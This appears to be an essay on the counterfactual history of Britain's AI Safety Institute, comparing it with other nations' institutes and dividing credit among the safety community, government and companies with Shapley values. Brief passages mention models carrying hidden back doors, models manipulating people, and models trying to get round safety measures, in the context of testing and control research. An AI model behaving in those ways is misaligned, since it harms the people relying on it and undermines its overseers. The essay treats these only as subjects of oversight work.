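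Takaichi wanted a summit as well. According to Jiji Press' *Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan* (2025), she told the same meeting in December 2025 that "AI will dictate our national power", and she called for a "counteroffensive" in the field. The summit she had in mind would still cover the risks of AI. A British summit on opportunity might likewise have included a session on misuse and a paragraph about it in the communiqué.

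The French and Indian summits are weaker evidence for this alternative than they seem, because their hosts inherited a series that other governments already attended. Sunak would have had to persuade leaders to come to something new when the G7 and the EU were already working on AI. Without the extinction statement, he would also have lacked the reason he gave in public for hurrying. He might have held no event, or a smaller conference for investors, which seems unlikely to have produced a declaration about catastrophic harm, a testing agreement with AI companies or Bengio's review.

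### A unit inside the security services

The British evidence that the government would have set up a secret testing unit is weak. The intelligence agencies took part in the October risk assessment and the taskforce's advisory board, which shows that they were interested, but not that they had plans or money for a unit of their own.

American policy gives this alternative more support. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Japan's Cabinet Office, its new priorities included examining rival countries' AI systems and looking for hidden back doors in them. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order for the government to test frontier models' hacking abilities before release, with developers giving agencies up to 30 days of early access. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), from Founders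 Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, describes the order as a sign that even the United States was now acting. An administration with little patience for safety advocates had decided for its own reasons to test models. But it did so three years after Sunak, and it already had a testing body that Biden's officials had set up.

A British security unit would have known a lot about cyberattacks and pathogens but had less reason to study loss of control. AI researchers with public careers would have been less keen to join. The unit would probably have published nothing and given away no testing software, so its findings would have been available to ministers but not to Parliament, other countries or outside researchers.

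### The same institute, later

Sunak might also have founded nothing in 2023, and a successor might have founded much the same institute later. Founders Pledge considers it settled that "sufficiently capable models force a government response whatever the politics". After Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, for example, any British prime minister would have wanted officials who could examine it.

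Ministers might have acted before that. The United States had apparently been planning its own institute well before Bletchley, so Britain could have copied it instead of the other way round. Companies might also have encouraged Britain to set one up. CSIS records that in October 2024 Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the firms that asked Congress to establish the American institute in law. But one of their arguments was that other countries were setting up institutes, a trend Britain had started.

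An institute founded in response to Mythos could not have tested it within days, as the real one did, because Hogarth's team took most of a year to grow to a useful size even with the safety community's help. It might have been ready for the next such model, or the one after.

These alternatives could have followed one another. The most plausible sequence is a growth programme in 2023 with a little safety work attached, perhaps a modest conference, and then an institute in 2025 or 2026, once the Americans had one or a model had caused alarm. The government could also have set up a unit inside GCHQ at any point, but there is less evidence for this.

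### What other governments built

It seems possible to check these guesses against other countries. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared seven bodies, and CSIS and the Japanese government have published further details.

| Body | Founded | Early budget | Remit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | November 2023 | About £50 million a year | Testing, research and international work |
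| United States | Announced November 2023, working by early 2024 | $10 million for 2024–25 | Testing and standards |
| Japan | February 2024 | ¥380 million (about $2.5 million) in an extra budget for 2024 | Guides, standards and testing methods |
| EU AI Office | Early 2024 | €46.5 million to set up | Enforcing the AI Act, and testing |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | Funded in 2022, named a safety institute in May 2024 | $37 million to set up | Research |
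| Canada | Announced April 2024 | C$50 million over an unstated period | Testing |
| France's evaluation programme | Announced May 2024 | Unclear | Research, innovation and testing |
| Australia | Undecided in late 2024, opened in 2026 | None by late 2024 | AI security |

Six other governments had started or announced similar bodies by the middle of 2024, but this is weak evidence that Britain would have had an institute by then whatever its advisers thought, because several of those governments were following Britain. Araujo and colleagues write that the American and Japanese institutes were "heavily influenced" by the British process that led to Bletchley. They did not set out to explain why the institutes appeared, so this is an informed description and not a test. The summits also helped to spread the idea. According to the Carnegie Endowment, more than 20 countries affirmed the role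 of safety institutes at the Seoul summit. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries, "often with UK assistance".

Japan has given two official accounts of how its institute began. In slides from July 2026, the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) traces its origins to the G7's Hiroshima process, which Japan had led. The Cabinet Office of Japan writes that Bletchley prompted Britain and the United States to found institutes, and that Japan followed after an instruction from Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, in December 2023. G7 leaders approved the Hiroshima framework that month, so both accounts may be right. Japan had its own reasons to act on advanced AI, and Britain provided the model for an institute.

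The EU is the most independent case, because it began designing an institution to govern AI in 2021, before ChatGPT, and would have created its AI Office without Bletchley. CFG's *The AI Safety Institute Network*, a think tank's comparison, points out that the Office enforces a law and has to weigh safety against innovation and the spread of AI. A government can therefore come to test frontier models through ordinary regulation. Sunak had rejected that route, and without safety advocates Britain would have had even less reason to take it.

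Singapore turned an existing research centre into its AI safety institute. Britain could have done the same with the Alan Turing Institute, its national centre for data science and AI. Rachovitsa's *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* describes how the Turing had worked with the Council of Europe since 2020 on a method for assessing how AI affects human rights. An institute that grew out of that work would probably have focused more on discrimination and less on biological weapons.

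Each of these countries also had a safety community of some kind. The American charities were active in Washington, and Bengio lives in Canada. There is no true control, which would be a rich country with a strong AI industry, no safety advocates and no British example to copy.

### Why the name is not enough

Japan is more useful as evidence about the quality of an institute. Japan's Cabinet Office judged in April 2026 that the country's two-year-old institute lacked the people and money to build its own testing tools or run tests. The institute had 31 staff, some on loan from other bodies, and could only write guides for companies. It had paid NEC and other firms to develop a tool that checks whether AI produces harmful content, and had published the tool under its own name. It had not studied whether a model might contain a back door or be designed to misbehave.

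The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) lists guides to evaluating and attacking models, advice on responding to AI incidents, and much work on international standards. Its definition of safety covers fairness, privacy, security and transparency. This work is useful, and much of it is what critics of Bletchley wanted more of. But a prime minister couldn't have learned from it whether Mythos could bring down a company's network.

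Japan's governing party has asked for the British institute to be the benchmark for Japan's own. Takaichi wanted a staff of 200 to match it, although other counts put the British staff nearer 100. Officials are planning for 60 in the first year and 100 within three years. Japan had money, security worries and its own G7 process, but these were not enough to produce a strong institute quickly. Japan also budgeted far less than Britain, so it is impossible to say how much of the difference came from the people London could recruit.

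AISI's staff in London were good by an outside measure. In May 2024 the institute reported that AI agents built by its researchers ranked among the top three in a public contest for AI assistants. In late 2025 Rachovitsa still called the British institute the only well-resourced one.

Britain had testers without legal powers, whereas the EU's AI Office gained powers to enforce its rules on frontier models in August 2026 but had too few testers. Founders Pledge was paying outside groups $700,000 that year to develop tests of whether models manipulate people, because the Office lacked the capacity.

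### Putting numbers on the delay

A rough calculation helps to show which assumptions matter, though its figures are invented for illustration and nobody has measured the real ones. An institute counts as comparable here if its own specialists can test the most advanced models before release. The calculation assumes that without the safety community, Britain's chance of having a comparable institute would have been 0.2 in 2024, 0.5 in 2025 and 0.8 in 2026.

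The institute existed in all three years, so the community's contribution in each year is one minus the chance that Britain would have had an institute anyway. If those chances were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the community added 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.5 institute-years out of three. If they were 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95, it added 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.75.

The two sets of probabilities may differ because they assume different things about who was missing. The lower set fits a world with no safety community anywhere, where the American institute might also have been late, while the higher set fits one where only the British part was missing and the British government could have copied the United States within a year.

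The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Chances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 | Chances of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| The substitute is just as good | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| The substitute is 60 per cent as useful | 2.1 | 1.65 |
| The substitute is 20 per cent more useful | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Equally good, counted up to 2030 with the 2026 chance unchanged | 2.3 | 0.95 |
| Equally good, with harms worth half an institute-year | 1.0 | 0.25 |

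The substitute's quality matters most in the faster case. If a late substitute had been only 60 per cent as useful, the community's contribution would more than double, from 0.75 to 1.65, because the years in which Britain had the substitute would also have been worth less. Japan's experience makes a figure below 100 per cent plausible. But a substitute could also have been better, for example if ministers had founded it after a frightening incident and given it the power to demand models from developers.

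The estimate of the community's effect could rise or fall depending on how long the institute, or a substitute, lasts. If Britain might never have founded a comparable institute, the community's contribution keeps growing a little every year. If the real institute closed at the end of 2026 while a substitute would have lasted, the early start would look like a mistake. With the lower set of probabilities, the community would lose 0.8 institute-years in each later year, and its total up to 2030 would fall from 1.5 to minus 1.7. Closure is unlikely now that Burnham has praised the institute, though it wasn't an absurd worry when Labour took over in 2024.

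The value of the harms, half an institute-year, is the most arbitrary number in the table. It would be right if, for example, the institute's existence cut the chance of an AI law in 2026 by ten percentage points and a year of that law was worth five years of testing. The total could be negative if the law was worth much more or the institute did more to delay it.

The sum also treats every year alike, although a tester was probably more useful in 2026, when models could break into networks, than in 2024. If 2025 counts double and 2026 triple, the community's share of the total value under the lower set of chances falls from 50 to 40 per cent, because its contribution was largest in 2024. This weighting may understate the value of the early years, since the staff who tested Mythos had been learning how to do it since 2023.

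### Dividing the credit

On those assumptions, the community made a difference of 1.5 institute-years. This is not its share of the credit, because differences measured this way can add up to more than the total. Without a willing government there would have been no institute, so by the same method the government made a difference of three institute-years. Together these come to 4.5 institute-years, or 150 per cent of what existed.

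*Shapley values* (Sempere 2019), a post for effective altruists, describes a case in which Alice and Bob each give $1,000 to a project that needs $2,000 and is worth 15 units of benefit. Neither gift achieves anything alone, so each made a difference of 15, and the credits add up to 30. When either party would have been enough, the credits add up to zero. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and each would have done so without the other, so neither made a difference.

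The Shapley value, from the mathematics of cooperation, gives each party a share, and the shares always add up to the actual total. A party's share is the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could have joined. Alice adds nothing if she comes first and 15 if she comes second, so she gets 7.5. Bob gets the same, and Newton and Leibniz also get half each.

Under the same lower set of chances, the government alone would have produced 1.5 expected institute-years, the community alone none, and the two together three. The community adds nothing if it joins first and 1.5 if it joins second, an average of 0.75. The government adds 1.5 if it joins first and three if it joins second, an average of 2.25. The community's share of the three institute-years is therefore a quarter.

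The result changes if the AI companies count as a separate party. Suppose the institute is worthless unless companies let it test their models. The government and the companies would then have produced 1.5 institute-years without the safety community and three with it, and any other combination would have produced nothing.

| Order of joining | Government adds | Companies add | Community adds |
|---|---|---|---|
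| Government, companies, community | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Government, community, companies | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Companies, government, community | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Companies, community, government | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Community, government, companies | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Community, companies, government | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.5 |

The community's share drops from a quarter to a sixth, although its work has not changed. Splitting the government into Sunak, Donelan and the Treasury would reduce it further if all three were necessary. Sempere acknowledges that the results depend on how one groups the parties. He asks whether he is "bean counting" and admits that he has no good answer.

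The method is more helpful for individuals. In another of Sempere's examples, one job is worth 100 units and three equally good people could fill it. No single candidate makes a difference, because another would have taken the job. The Shapley value gives the employer 75 and each candidate 8.33, including the two who did not get the job. Rajkumar, Clifford and de Zoete have each been described in print as a creator of the institute. If people with similar skills were available, most of the credit for their work belongs to whoever created their posts, but they deserve much more if nobody else could have done it.

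Neither kind of credit for 2023 tells a donor whether to pay for another policy adviser, because that depends on what the new adviser would change. Small contributions are especially hard to value. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, object that effective altruists' methods of assessing charities rest on an assumption about the size of benefits that is often false. The assumption fails when benefits come in jumps. Ministers either set up an institute or they don't, so nine memos might achieve nothing and a tenth might persuade them, in which case giving each memo a tenth of the credit would misstate what every one of them did.

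### What funders have said

Funders of AI safety have published opinions on this history but apparently no probability estimates. The Effective Altruism Forum user lukeprog, who works on AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote in a personal capacity that most concrete progress on the worst risks had come from "dozens of people toiling away mostly behind-the-scenes for years". He listed the network of safety institutes as "arguably" an example. He funds that sort of work and was arguing that it had achieved more than public campaigning, so he had reason to rate it highly, yet he still hedged. He was also writing about the network, not Britain's decision to found the first institute.

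His employer, Coefficient Giving, claims less. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published while the foundation was still called Open Philanthropy, appeals to other donors and lists past successes. These include two sets of questions, on hacking and biology, used to test models before release, courses that trained some of the British institute's staff, and Redwood Research's work on keeping control of models that try to get round safety measures, which the institute has taken up. The list does not include the founding of the institute. A foundation might leave that out to avoid seeming to meddle in another country's politics, but the successes it does claim all concern how well the institute does its job.

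Founders Pledge believes that capable models force governments to act, which implies that Britain would eventually have done something without the safety community. It still gave CLTR $100,000 in the first half of 2026 to defend Britain's safety institutions through polling and work with the press, because it thought that political support had weakened under Starmer and that ministers could quickly dismantle what had taken years to build. These positions are consistent if a forced response can be a bad one, and Founders Pledge says the only open question is whether the response will be good. Within months Burnham was quoting the institute to Parliament. The grant may have helped a little, but that autumn's cyberattacks and new models would have made closing the institute very hard to defend anyway.
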